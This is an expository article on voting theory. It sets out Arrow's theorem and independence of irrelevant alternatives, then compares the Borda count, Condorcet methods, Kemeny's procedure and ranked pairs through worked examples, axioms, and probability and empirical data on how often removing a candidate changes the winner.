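The modern version of Arrow's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, has five conditions. With three or more candidates and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all five. A rule can meet any four of them, as the right-hand column shows.

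| Condition | Requirement | A rule that meets the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule accepts every possible profile. | Majority comparison of each pair, used only on suitable profiles |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. | Majority comparison of each pair, with three or more voters |
| Weak Pareto | If every voter ranks x above y, so does the collective ranking. | The same fixed ranking, whatever the votes |
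| Non-dictatorship | No voter's preference between two candidates always prevails. | A copy of one chosen voter's ranking |
| Arrow's independence | The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x and y. | The Borda count |

Arrow's 1950 version had two conditions in place of weak Pareto. Raising a candidate on some ballots could never hurt that candidate, and no collective preference could be fixed in advance. Together with independence, these conditions imply weak Pareto.

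Arrow's article gives the proof for two voters and three candidates. When the ballots contain no ties, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose voter 1 prefers x to y, voter 2 prefers y to x, and the collective ranking puts x above y. By independence, voter 1 prevails on x over y whenever the two disagree in this way, wherever z stands.
2. Let voter 1 rank x, y, z, and let voter 2 put y first, with x and z in either order. The collective ranking puts x above y by step 1 and y above z by unanimity, so it must put x above z. Voter 1 therefore prevails on x over z, whatever voter 2 thinks of those two.
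3. Repeating step 2 with other rankings extends this result to every pair, so voter 1 is a dictator.
4. To avoid a dictator, the collective ranking must declare a tie whenever the voters disagree about two candidates. Let voter 1 rank x, y, z and voter 2 rank z, x, y. They disagree about x and z and about y and z, so z ties with both x and y. That makes x and y tie, although both voters prefer x to y.

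Arrow's article says that the result holds for any number of voters. To see why, call a group decisive if the collective ranking follows it whenever its members agree about two candidates. Unanimity makes the whole electorate decisive. Take any decisive group of two or more voters and split it into G and H. Let the voters in G rank x, y, z, those in H rank z, x, y, and everyone else y, z, x. Everyone in G and H prefers x to y, so the collective ranking puts x above y. It must then put x above z, which only G prefers, or z above y, which only H prefers. Whichever group gets its way against everyone else is decisive, by the reasoning in step 2. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive voter. The three rankings in the argument also produce a majority cycle when equal numbers of voters hold them.

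The Borda count avoids the contradiction because the claim in step 1 is false for it. If the two ballots are x, z, y and y, x, z, then x beats y by 3 points to 2. If they are x, y, z and y, z, x, then y beats x by 3 to 2. In both cases the first voter prefers x to y and the second prefers y to x, but the position of z changes the result.

### What it means for the removal test

The previous section used a majority cycle to show that any rule that always names one winner and follows the majority between two candidates fails the removal test in at least one election. Arrow's theorem extends this result to rules that do not follow the majority.

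A rule that always names one winner, recounts after each withdrawal and passes the removal test on every profile can be used to rank all the candidates. The winner goes first, the winner after that candidate is removed goes second, and so on. If x ranks above y, then x won from a set that included y, so x also wins when only x and y remain. That result depends only on how the voters rank x and y, so the ranking satisfies Arrow's independence. If the rule also elects x over y whenever every voter prefers x, the ranking satisfies weak Pareto, and by Arrow's theorem some voter is a dictator.

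Any acceptable rule for ranked ballots that always names one winner therefore fails the removal test on some profile, as long as there are at least three candidates and voters may rank them in any order. So a failure is not in itself a reason to reject the Borda count in favour of another ranked rule. The rules have to be compared by which profiles they fail on and how often they fail. Condorcet methods have an advantage here because they fail only on profiles without a Condorcet winner, while the Borda count also fails on some profiles that have one. Grofman also proves the result for Condorcet methods in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*.

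Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use more than the order of the candidates on each ballot. Osborne (1976), in *Irrelevant Alternatives and Social Welfare*, splits Arrow's independence into three requirements on the collective ranking of any set of options. The ranking must depend only on individual tastes (individualism), use only the order of each person's preferences (ordinalism), and not depend on options outside the set (localism). The Borda count violates localism. Range voting violates ordinalism instead, because it uses voters' grades.

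### Single-peaked preferences

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to accept every profile, but in some settings certain rankings are unlikely to occur. Suppose the candidates lie on a line, such as from left to right in politics. A profile is single-peaked if every voter has a favourite point on the line and, on each side of it, likes candidates less the further away they are. A voter can rank two candidates on opposite sides of the favourite in either order. The encyclopedia's example is three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible, Mama as cold as possible, and Baby prefers it warm, then hot, then cold.

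Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority comparisons always produce a ranking when the profile is single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. Suppose the voters are lined up from left to right by their favourites, and m is the middle voter's favourite. The middle voter and everyone to their right prefer m to any candidate on the left of m, and together they are a majority. The same holds on the other side, so m is the Condorcet winner. For the bears, m is warm porridge. The profile is still single-peaked if m is deleted, so the same argument shows that some second-placed candidate beats all the rest, and repeating it completes the ranking.

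Majority rule therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, provided the permitted profiles vary enough that no single voter always gets their way. It also passes the removal test, since a Condorcet winner always exists.

With an even number of voters, the results of pairwise majority votes may not form a ranking, even when preferences are single-peaked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two voters who rank C, A, B and B, C, A, which is single-peaked along the line B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. Moulin's solution, published in 1980, was to add a fixed extra ballot to make the number odd.

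The Borda count still violates independence when profiles are restricted in this way. The five-voter election is single-peaked along the line A, B, C. Three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. If those two voters change their ballots to B, A, C, the profile is still single-peaked, but the Borda winner changes from B to A. Deleting C has the same effect. Arrow's election, in which a candidate is deleted, is also single-peaked, along the line w, z, x, y.

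Single-peaked preferences help majority rule because they rule out cycles. They don't stop the Borda count from violating independence, because the number of candidates ranked between A and B can still differ from ballot to ballot. If B is between A and C on the spectrum, a voter whose favourite is B can rank either A or C second, so C may or may not come between B and A on the ballot.

### Reasons for the condition, and the objection before Arrow

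In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow defended independence by arguing that we can observe people's preferences only among available options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections. Hansson replied that this argument concerns one set of available options, while Arrow's condition applies to every set. Gerry Mackie argued that the word "irrelevant" is misleading. In the 2000 US presidential election, Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and voters' opinions of him were as observable as their opinions of Bush and Gore, but Arrow's condition forbids using their opinions of Nader to rank Bush against Gore.

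Another argument for the condition is that when a voting rule violates it, voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the five-voter election, B wins if everyone votes honestly. If the three voters who prefer A rank the candidates A, C, B instead of A, B, C, the scores become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, and A wins. These voters change the winner by moving C above B, without changing the order of A and B.

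Blin considers this the strongest reason for requiring independence, and bases the case on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that with three or more candidates, only a dictatorial rule can guarantee that no voter ever gains by misreporting their preferences. But the theorem also weakens the argument as a reason to prefer Condorcet methods to the Borda count, because voters can sometimes manipulate Condorcet methods too. In practice, the comparison depends on how easily voters can manipulate each rule.

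The objection to the Borda count is much older than Arrow's condition. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives before Arrow* (McLean, 1995) traces the history back to Borda and Condorcet. According to the encyclopedia, McLean later identified the first statement of independence in Condorcet's 1785 *Essai*. Condorcet complained that Borda's method relies on irrelevant factors, because it uses voters' opinions of a third candidate to judge between two others.

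In Blin's account, Condorcet treated a ranking of x, y, z as three separate statements: x is better than y, y is better than z, and x is better than z. The result between x and y should then depend only on the voters' statements about x and y, which is Arrow's independence. Blin believes Condorcet worried mainly about dishonest voting, and recounts that Borda, when challenged on this, replied that his system was only for honest men. Blin's view of Condorcet's motive is partly interpretation, since much of Condorcet's discussion concerns how likely voters are to judge correctly. In the five-voter election, B wins because of voters' sincere opinions of C, so the objection does not depend on dishonesty.

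## Weaker tests, and the case for keeping the Borda count

Since every acceptable rule for ranked ballots fails the removal test on some profile, theorists have proposed weaker tests that limit which candidates may drop out. One test removes candidates from either end of the collective ranking. Another removes clones (candidates that every voter ranks next to one another), and a third removes dominated candidates. The Borda count fails all three in the five-voter election, where three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. C finishes last, and because every voter ranks it directly below B, it is both a clone of B and dominated by B. Yet removing C changes the winner from B to A.

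Defenders of the Borda count accept these failures but don't consider them faults. They argue that C's place on the ballots is evidence of how strongly people prefer B to A, and that Condorcet methods fail an equally reasonable test that removes voters instead of candidates.

### Removing the first or last candidate in the ranking

Young's local independence condition, as set out in Electowiki's *Local independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires the remaining candidates to keep their order if either the winner or the last-placed candidate drops out. If the winner drops out, the runner-up therefore wins. Applying the condition repeatedly shows that any group of candidates in consecutive places keeps its order when everyone else leaves.

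The Borda count fails the first part in the five-voter election, and it fails the second part when all five ballots are reversed. Three voters then rank C, B, A and two rank A, C, B, so C scores 8, A scores 4 and B scores 3. If C, the winner, withdraws, B beats A by 3 votes to 2.

Kemeny's procedure, which chooses the ranking with the most pairwise agreements, passes both parts. Suppose the last-placed candidate leaves and some new order of the others has more agreements than the old one. Putting that candidate back at the bottom adds the same number of agreements to either order, so the new order would still have more, and the procedure would not have chosen the old one. The same argument works when the winner leaves, with the winner put back at the top.

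In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle (33 votes for A over B, 42 for B over C, 35 for C over A), Kemeny's method ranks the candidates B, C, A. Removing A leaves B ahead of C, and removing B leaves C ahead of A, but removing C, the runner-up, puts A ahead of B. In any three-candidate cycle, removing one of the losers must change the winner. Local independence rules out the last-placed candidate, so that loser can only be the runner-up.

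Young proved that Kemeny's procedure is the only rule that combines local independence with a few standard conditions, according to *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022). The rule must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, and respect unanimous preferences. It must also satisfy reinforcement, which means that if two groups of voters separately produce the same ranking, the combined group produces it too. Young describes local independence in *Optimal Group Decisions* as a slight weakening of independence of irrelevant alternatives. That description is fair with three candidates, but with ten, local independence guarantees nothing when one of the middle eight withdraws.

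### Removing a clone

Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, define a set of clones as two or more candidates, but not all of them, such that no voter ranks an outsider between them or level with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one of them meets two requirements:

- Some member of the set wins after the removal exactly when some member won before it.
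- A candidate outside the set wins after the removal exactly when that candidate won before it.

The idea comes from picturing candidates as points in a space of political positions. If several candidates share a point, voters will rank them together, and the number of candidates there shouldn't affect which point wins. Zavist and Tideman apply this even when every voter prefers clone x to clone y. If x deserves to win but is unavailable, y should win instead.

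In the five-voter election, B and C are clones, and adding C moves the victory from A to that pair. More clones can overcome a larger majority. Suppose that n voters choose between A and B, that a share p of them prefers A, and that k clones of B then enter, all of which every voter ranks directly below B. The Borda scores become

A: np(k + 1)

B: n(1 − p)(k + 1) + npk

and B's lead is n[(1 − p)(k + 1) − p]. Each of B's supporters now counts k + 1 times as much as each of A's. If nine voters out of ten prefer A, nine clones are enough for B to win by 91 points to 90.

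This works only if voters agree that the clones are worse than B. If voters instead split evenly on every pair drawn from B and its clones, each of these candidates scores n(1 − p) + nk/2. A's lead over each is n(k + 2)(p − 1/2), so A wins whenever a majority prefers A. The candidate that helps B most is a copy of B that voters recognise as slightly worse.

Ranked pairs, a Condorcet method that Tideman introduced in 1987, avoids this problem. It takes the pairwise majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. In the 60-voter cycle, it accepts B over C, then C over A, and skips A over B, so B wins. If we add a clone of A that every voter ranks directly below A, the rule accepts A over the clone, B over C, and C over both A and the clone. It skips the two remaining majorities, so B still wins. The Borda count also elects B in the original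 election, but adding the clone makes A win with 118 points to B's 96.

Tideman's original version of ranked pairs is not independent of clones in rare cases where majorities are equal. Zavist and Tideman give an election with nine voters and seven candidates in which ten pairwise majorities have the same size. One candidate can win under some ways of breaking these ties, but only while a clone of another candidate is running. Zavist and Tideman prove that ranked pairs is completely independent of clones if one voter's ranking settles the ties in a prescribed way.

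When all the majorities differ in size, ranked pairs also satisfies local independence. The rule skips a majority for x over y only if the majorities it has already accepted place y above x, either directly or through a chain of other candidates. That chain can't include the overall winner, because the rule accepts no majority against that candidate, or the last-placed candidate, because it accepts no majority in that candidate's favor. Removing either one therefore leaves the decisions about the remaining candidates unchanged.

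Kemeny's procedure is not independent of clones. In the 60-voter cycle, its ranking B, C, A overrides only A's six-vote majority over B. With four clones of A added, each directly below the last on every ballot, keeping B first and C second would override five such majorities, a total of 30 votes. Ranking C first, then A and its clones, then B overrides only B's 24-vote majority over C, so the winner changes from B to C.

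### Removing a dominated candidate

Passing the other two tests does not guarantee that a rule passes the milder removal test for dominated candidates. The following 13 voters all rank B above D:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B | D | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B | D |
| 3 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | A | D | C |

Adding D, a dominated candidate, changes the winner from B to A under both ranked pairs and Kemeny's procedure. Without D, B beats C by 9 to 4, C beats A by 8 to 5 and A beats B by 7 to 6. Both rules resolve this cycle by overriding the smallest majority, A's over B, and elect B. With D running, A beats D and D beats C, both by 9 to 4. These larger majorities put A above C, so ranked pairs skips C's majority over A and elects A. Kemeny's procedure also elects A, because overriding that one majority removes every cycle.

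The rule that Brams and Fishburn call Condorcet's procedure passes this test. It elects the candidate with the most votes in their worst two-way contest. Suppose every voter ranks b above d. Anyone who ranks another candidate a above b must also rank a above d, so a gets at least as many votes against d as against b, and the contest with d never lowers a's worst result. It cannot lower b's either, since b wins every vote in it, and d cannot win because its own worst result is zero. In the 13-voter election, B wins with or without D.

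Condorcet's procedure, however, fails the other two tests. In the 60-voter cycle it elects B, but if C, who finishes last, drops out, A wins. A also wins if three clones replace B and each loses to another clone by 40 to 20, because each clone's worst result is then 20 votes, below A's 25.

| Rule | Local independence | Independence of clones | Independence of dominated candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
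| Borda count | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Plurality | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Condorcet's procedure | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Kemeny's procedure | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Ranked pairs, with suitable tie-breaking for clones and no equal majorities for local independence | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Plurality's two failures both occur in Borda's 21-voter election. B and C are clones, and removing C, who finishes last, changes the winner from A to B. Under the three Condorcet methods in the table, removing a losing candidate can change the winner only when there is no Condorcet winner.

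### Maskin's argument from preference intensity

Maskin objects that Arrow's independence prevents a voting rule from using any evidence of how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. In one of his examples, 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. The Borda count gives 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, so x beats y by 245 points to 210 per hundred voters. If the first group changes to x, y, z, then y beats x by 255 to 245. Maskin thinks the result should change, because z's place between x and y in the first profile suggests that 45% of voters see a large difference between them.

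In this argument, an observer sees a voter's ranking but not how much the voter values each candidate. The observer knows only that the candidates are interchangeable, so that swapping their names would not change the probability of any combination of values. For any three values, x and y are further apart when z is ranked between them. If the values are 9, 5 and 2, for example, x and y have the values 9 and 2 when z is in the middle, but two neighbouring values when z is above or below both. Since the names are interchangeable, each set of three values is as likely in one case as in the other, so the expected gap between x and y is larger when z is between them.

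This also gives some support to Borda's equal steps. The gap between first and third is the sum of the two neighbouring gaps, so it is twice their average, which matches Borda's two points for the wide gap and one for each neighbouring gap. However, the observer cannot tell whether the gap between first and second is larger than the gap between second and third.

Maskin therefore replaces Arrow's condition with a modified one:

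- Suppose that every voter ranks x and y in the same order in two profiles and places the same number of candidates between them. Then the collective ranking of x and y is the same in both.

The Borda count satisfies this because a ballot gives the higher of two candidates one point more than the lower, plus a point for each candidate between them. Maskin proves that it is the only rule that satisfies the modified condition together with these requirements:

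- The rule produces a collective ranking for every profile.
- It treats all voters alike and all candidates alike.
- Raising x relative to y on some ballots never hurts x against y, and it breaks a tie between them if some voters switch from preferring y to preferring x.
- If several groups of voters separately produce the same ranking without ties, its top candidate also comes top when the groups combine.
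- The rule is continuous, so that as the shares of voters change gradually, two candidates cannot swap places without passing through a tie.

The proof assumes a continuum of voters, and Maskin leaves open how far the result holds for a finite number. He argues that nearly all standard rules meet the other requirements, so the modified condition is what distinguishes the Borda count from them. Pairwise majority comparison meets every requirement except the first, which it fails because its result can be a cycle.

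A special case shows how the proof works. Suppose every ballot is x, y, z or y, z, x or z, x, y. If a third of the voters cast each, all three candidates tie by symmetry. The ballots x, y, z and z, x, y both place x directly above y, so the modified condition makes them interchangeable when comparing x with y. So x and y tie whenever these two ballots together make up two-thirds of the total, and x needs more than two-thirds to finish ahead of y. In the five-voter election, only three-fifths of the voters prefer A to B, so B finishes ahead of A.

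The modified condition therefore doesn't protect the winner when a candidate drops out. It compares two profiles over the same candidates and applies only if the number of candidates between x and y stays the same on every ballot. Deleting C from the five-voter election reduces the number between B and A from one to zero on two ballots, so the condition doesn't apply, and the Borda winner changes.

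### Whether the modified condition rules out spoilers

Successive versions of Maskin's abstract differ in how they treat spoilers. In *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule* (2022), Maskin objected that Arrow's condition was stricter than necessary to rule out spoilers and ignored preference intensity. He offered the modified condition as an answer to both problems. In the abstract of the February 2024 manuscript, he explicitly claimed that the modified condition was still strong enough to rule out spoilers. The published abstract justifies the condition by preference intensity and doesn't mention spoilers, although Maskin still makes the claim in the article itself.

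The claim is true only for a narrow definition of a spoiler. In the article, s spoils the election for x if x beats y when every voter ranks s last, but y beats x once some voters move s to first place. Moving s from last to first doesn't change how many candidates each voter ranks between x and y, so under the modified condition it can't change which of them beats the other. This definition covers vote-splitting under plurality, where a candidate takes first-place votes from a similar rival.

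Under the Borda count, a candidate can change who wins by being ranked between two others. In the five-voter election, A would have won if C had not run, but C is not a spoiler by Maskin's definition because no voter ranks C first. The modified condition therefore does not prevent minor candidates from affecting the result.

### When a middle candidate is no evidence of intensity

The intensity argument relies on the candidates being interchangeable, which clones are not. Suppose C is a slightly worse copy of B, so every voter values C just below B. Voters who prefer A to B will rank A, B, C. Nearly all those who prefer B to A will rank B, C, A, however strongly they prefer B. C's position then depends only on which of A and B a voter prefers, which the ballot already shows. The Borda count still gives each of B's two supporters double weight, so they outweigh A's three by 4 to 3. People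 who want B to win can add such a candidate deliberately.

Maskin argues that interchangeability is reasonable because a society may choose its rule long before it knows who the candidates will be. At that point, x is as likely as y to be the candidate with a copy, so the assumption holds on average over future elections. But officials may have better information by the time they count the ballots. If every voter ranks C directly below B, that is evidence that C is not interchangeable with A. A rule that satisfies the modified condition cannot use this evidence, because it counts the candidates between B and A without considering which ones they are.

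Asking voters to grade the candidates would measure intensity directly, but Maskin rejects this option. We can check whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, but he knows of no comparable test for how strong the preference is. Offering lotteries would reveal attitudes to risk rather than strength of preference. Voters would also have a reason to exaggerate their grades even with only two candidates, whereas voters who rank two candidates have no reason to lie. These objections to grades are serious, but they don't make the number of candidates ranked between B and A a reliable measure of intensity.

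### Young's axioms and voters who cancel out

An older argument for the Borda count does not depend on intensity. Young showed in 1974 that it is the only rule for choosing winners that satisfies four axioms. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, state them for collective rankings, using a version of the result that Nitzan and Rubinstein proved in 1981:

- **Neutrality.** Renaming the candidates on the ballots renames them in the result and changes nothing else.
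- **Consistency.** If two separate groups of voters both rank a at least as high as b, so does the combined group. If either group ranks a strictly higher, the combined group does too.
- **Faithfulness.** With a single voter, the collective ranking is that voter's ranking.
- **Cancellation.** If every two-way contest is a tie, all the candidates tie.

Consistency means that a candidate who wins in both halves of a city also wins in the whole city. The Borda count satisfies it because each candidate's score in the city is the sum of their scores in the two halves. Plurality also satisfies consistency, but it violates cancellation, which requires all candidates to tie when every two-way contest is tied. If one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, every two-way contest is tied, yet plurality places B below A and C. The Borda count gives all three candidates 2 points.

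Pereira (2016), in *A 9-voter 3-candidate election example suggesting something is wrong*, shows how Condorcet methods conflict with consistency:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | A | C |

Five of the nine voters prefer A to B, and five prefer A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner. Six of the nine are split evenly among the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Among these six, each candidate comes first twice, second twice and third twice, so they seem to favour nobody. But if they are removed, the remaining voters are one with A, B, C and two with B, A, C, and B becomes the Condorcet winner, beating A by 2 to 1 and C by 3 to 0. The Borda count elects B both times, by 11 points to A's 10 among the nine voters and by 5 to 4 among the three.

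This example proves that no Condorcet method that treats voters alike and candidates alike can satisfy consistency. Such a method must declare a three-way tie between the candidates when only the six voters are counted, and it elects B when only the other three are counted. Consistency therefore requires B to win when the two groups are combined, but A is the Condorcet winner of the combined group.

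A defender of Condorcet methods can reply that the six voters' preferences between A and B do not cancel out. Four of them prefer A and two prefer B, so removing them reduces A's margin over B by two votes and changes the Condorcet winner. They balance only if C's place on their ballots counts in the comparison of A and B. If C withdraws instead, all nine voters still rank A and B, and A wins 5 to 4 under either method, so only the Borda winner changes.

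The two changes have the same source. Goto and Nakada use a result of Zwicker's from 1991 that splits every table of majority margins into two parts. With m candidates, one part gives x a margin over y equal to the difference between their net scores, divided by m. The other part is made up of cycles and adds nothing to anyone's net score. The nine-voter and five-voter elections have the same margins, and net scores of 2 for A, 4 for B and −6 for C, so they split in the same way:

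| Contest | Actual margin | Part from net scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +1 | −2/3 | +5/3 |
| B over C | +5 | +10/3 | +5/3 |
| C over A | −1 | −8/3 | +5/3 |

A's majority over B comes entirely from the cyclic part. Under Young's axioms, this part does not affect the ranking, because balanced cycles produce ties and adding a group of voters whose ballots produce a tie changes nothing. B therefore ranks ahead of A. Once C is removed, no cycle is possible, so the whole one-vote margin counts and A wins. Whether to prefer the Borda count here depends on whether support that forms part of a cycle should count in the comparison of A and B.

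The purpose of the vote may also matter. If voters are trying to identify the best candidate and sometimes make mistakes, the Condorcet winner is not always the most likely to be best. Young (1988) points out that the Borda count gives a better estimate in some situations, though he recommends Kemeny's procedure for finding the most likely complete ranking. His argument supports the Borda count where there is a correct answer to discover, but not for settling a conflict of interests.

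### Repeating the Borda count after each removal

Goto and Nakada ask what happens to Young's axioms if the ranking must also satisfy a condition called bottom independence. For every set of candidates, removing the candidate or candidates in last place and reapplying the rule must leave the others in the same order. This condition is close to the last-place half of local independence. The Borda count fails it in the five-voter election.

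A rule can meet the condition by building its ranking from the bottom. It calculates the Borda scores, puts the weakest candidates last, removes them and recalculates the scores for those who remain. Goto and Nakada call the rules that work this way recursive Borda rules. Three versions differ in how many candidates they remove in each round:

- Baldwin's rule removes whoever has the lowest score.
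- The strict Nanson rule removes everyone below the average score.
- Nanson's rule removes everyone at or below the average.

If all the remaining candidates have the same score, each rule stops and declares a tie. In the five-voter election, all three rules elect A. The average score is 5, so C, with 2 points, is eliminated. A then beats B by 3 votes to 2.

Goto and Nakada prove that no recursive Borda rule satisfies Young's consistency. The nine-voter election shows the conflict for Baldwin's rule. The six balanced voters produce a tie, and the other three elect B after C is eliminated. When all nine vote, the six don't affect the first round, so C is again eliminated, but their votes then give A a 5 to 4 win over B.

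This suggests a weaker form of consistency that applies only to the current round. If two groups of voters would each remove the same candidate, the combined group must remove that candidate too, and adding a group that is completely tied must not change who goes out. Goto and Nakada also weaken faithfulness, requiring only that a single voter's favourite survive the first round. They prove that these two axioms, with neutrality, cancellation and bottom independence, hold for exactly one class of recursive Borda rules, which includes all three versions above. Together, the axioms imply that Borda scores decide who goes out in each round, although they do not mention those scores.

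Every rule in this class elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, although none of the axioms requires it. A Condorcet winner has an above-average score in every set of candidates that includes them, and these rules never remove a candidate with an above-average score. Goto and Nakada prove the converse, that any recursive Borda rule that always elects the Condorcet winner never removes a candidate with an above-average score. If a rule could remove such a candidate, some other profile with proportional scores would make that candidate the Condorcet winner, and the rule would remove them there too.

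Young's case for the Borda count therefore depends on applying consistency to the complete ranking. If we apply it one round at a time and require the remaining candidates to keep their order when last-placed candidates are removed, similar axioms lead to Condorcet methods instead. These methods still fail the full removal test when there is a cycle. In the 60-voter cycle, Baldwin's rule removes C and elects A, but C wins if B withdraws.

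Goto and Nakada report that two recursive Borda rules, Baldwin and Nanson, have also been used in elections at the University of Melbourne and in the city of Marquette, Michigan. Marquette repealed its ordinance in 1933 because the count was too complex.

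## How often removal changes the winner: probability models and real votes

Arrow's theorem shows that some failures of the removal test are unavoidable, but not how often they occur. The Borda count fails the test in about 18% of three-candidate elections under the most common probability model of voters. In real American elections, it fails in about 3% to 10% of cases, depending on how the count treats incomplete ballots.

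### Two models of a random electorate

The impartial culture model assumes that each voter picks a ranking independently and that every ranking is equally likely. With three candidates, each of the six rankings has a probability of 1/6. The impartial anonymous culture model uses only the number of voters who hold each ranking, and assumes that every possible set of these numbers is equally likely.

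With three voters and three candidates, the two models already give different probabilities of a majority cycle. Impartial culture treats all 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles as equally likely. A cycle needs the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, or the reverse of all three. The three voters can hold either set of rankings in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles are cycles, or 5.6%. Impartial anonymous culture treats the 56 ways of dividing three voters among the six rankings as equally likely. Two of these are cycles, or 3.6%.

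The models differ more in large electorates. With two candidates and 1,000 voters, the first candidate's share falls between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time under impartial culture. Under impartial anonymous culture, it falls in that range only about 6% of the time, because every result from 0–1,000 to 1,000–0 is equally likely.

Neither model resembles a real electorate. Under impartial culture, each voter's ranking is drawn independently and at random, so almost every contest between two candidates in a large electorate is close to a tie. A few points gained against a third candidate can easily decide the result. Impartial anonymous culture allows landslides, but it also ignores similarities between candidates, so a left-wing voter is as likely to rank the right-wing candidate second as the centrist. The models are useful for comparing rules under the same conditions, but they do not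 predict how often a rule will fail in practice.

### Failure rates under the models

Gehrlein and Fishburn (1980), in *Robustness of positional scoring over subsets of alternatives*, calculated how well the results of scoring rules survive removals under impartial culture, as the number of voters grows without limit. Kamwa and Merlin (2015), in *Scoring rules over subsets of alternatives*, report their results and extend them. With three candidates, the winner changes this often:

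| Candidate who leaves | Borda count | Plurality |
|---|---|---|
| Second-placed | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| Third-placed | 14.7% | 24.5% |

The two Borda failures never occur in the same election. If they did, the winner would lose to both rivals head to head, and the Borda count never elects such a candidate. The sum of the two rates, 17.8%, is therefore the share of elections in which some removal changes the Borda winner. Plurality can elect a candidate who loses both contests, so its total is between 24.5% and 34.4%.

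Condorcet methods fail only when there is a cycle, and the same model gives the probability of that. A's margins over B and C tend towards a joint normal distribution. Two-thirds of the ballots place A first or last and move both margins in the same direction, while the other third move them in opposite directions, so the correlation is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The probability that A wins both contests is then

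1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π = 30.4%.

At most one candidate can win both pairwise contests, so a Condorcet winner exists in three times that share of elections, or 91.2%. A Condorcet method that always names one winner therefore fails in the remaining 8.8%, about half the Borda rate. The Borda count fails in those elections too, and its other failures occur when a Condorcet winner exists but the Borda count elects someone else.

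Kamwa and Merlin's own calculations cover elections with four candidates. The table gives the probability that the winner changes when one loser leaves. "Vote for two" gives one point to each of a voter's top two candidates.

| Candidate who leaves | Borda count | Plurality | Vote for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-placed | 3.3% | 12.6% | 21.9% |
| Third-placed | 13.1% | 24.9% | 33.0% |
| Fourth-placed | 14.2% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
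| Average | 10.2% | 21.8% | 30.6% |

Under all three rules, removing the last-placed candidate changes the winner most often. Removing the runner-up eliminates the winner's closest rival, who stays in the race if a weaker candidate leaves instead.

The averages describe the removal of one loser chosen at random. An organiser who can choose which loser to remove can change the winner more often. The probability that at least one of the three removals changes the Borda winner is between 14.2%, the largest of the three individual probabilities, and 30.6%, their sum. If the organiser can remove two losers at once, the probability of being able to change the winner is at least 20%, because Gehrlein and Fishburn's results show that the Borda winner loses to the runner-up head to head that often.

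Kamwa and Merlin also prove that, among all scoring rules, the Borda count is the most likely to keep the remaining three candidates in the same order. On average it does so 78% of the time, compared with 59% for plurality and 47% for voting for two. It completely reverses their order less than 0.4% of the time. Saari had shown that fewer inconsistent lists of rankings are possible under the Borda count than under other positional rules. Inconsistency is also less likely with the Borda count, at least under impartial culture.

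The advantage depends slightly on the model. Kamwa and Merlin cite a result by Cervone and colleagues that, for three candidates under impartial anonymous culture, the scoring rule that most often elects the Condorcet winner gives second place about 0.37 of the points for first, while Borda gives it half. With three candidates, only a Condorcet winner can still win whichever rival is removed, so this rule also fails the removal test least often, and the Borda count does nearly as well.

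### How often a Condorcet winner exists

A Condorcet winner remains one when any other candidate is removed, but this matters little if Condorcet winners rarely exist. Under the impartial culture model, they become less likely as candidates are added. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) gives a probability of at least 63% for seven candidates, and notes the criticism that the model seriously underestimates how often Condorcet winners exist.

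Results differ greatly under other models. In a spatial model, voters and candidates are points, and voters prefer closer candidates. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites simulations by Brandt and Seedig with 15 voters, in which a Condorcet winner exists 98% of the time with three candidates and 59% of the time with 50. *Map of Elections* (2024) generated 480 elections from many models, and 264 of them (55%) had a Condorcet winner. Almost all the elections from some models had a Condorcet winner, but only one generated by impartial culture did, so an overall figure like 55% mostly reflects which models the researchers chose.

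Real political ballots give a much clearer answer. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections:

| Collection | Elections | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| United States, mostly public offices | 538 | 99.6% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

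Other studies of real elections agree with the figures for political elections. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) found no Condorcet winner in 13 of 1,171 elections, and *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in more than 99% of its elections.

The two American exceptions were close. In the 2021 election for Ward 2 of the Minneapolis city council, with roughly 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters had moved Arab above Worlobah, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, the smallest of the three margins was 46 votes.

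The figures for political elections do not hold for every kind of vote, as the online polls show. These polls can be on any subject, and those with a Condorcet winner had an average of nine options and only 33 ballots. With so few voters, some head-to-head contests end in ties, and a candidate who ties even one is not a Condorcet winner, even if nobody beats them.

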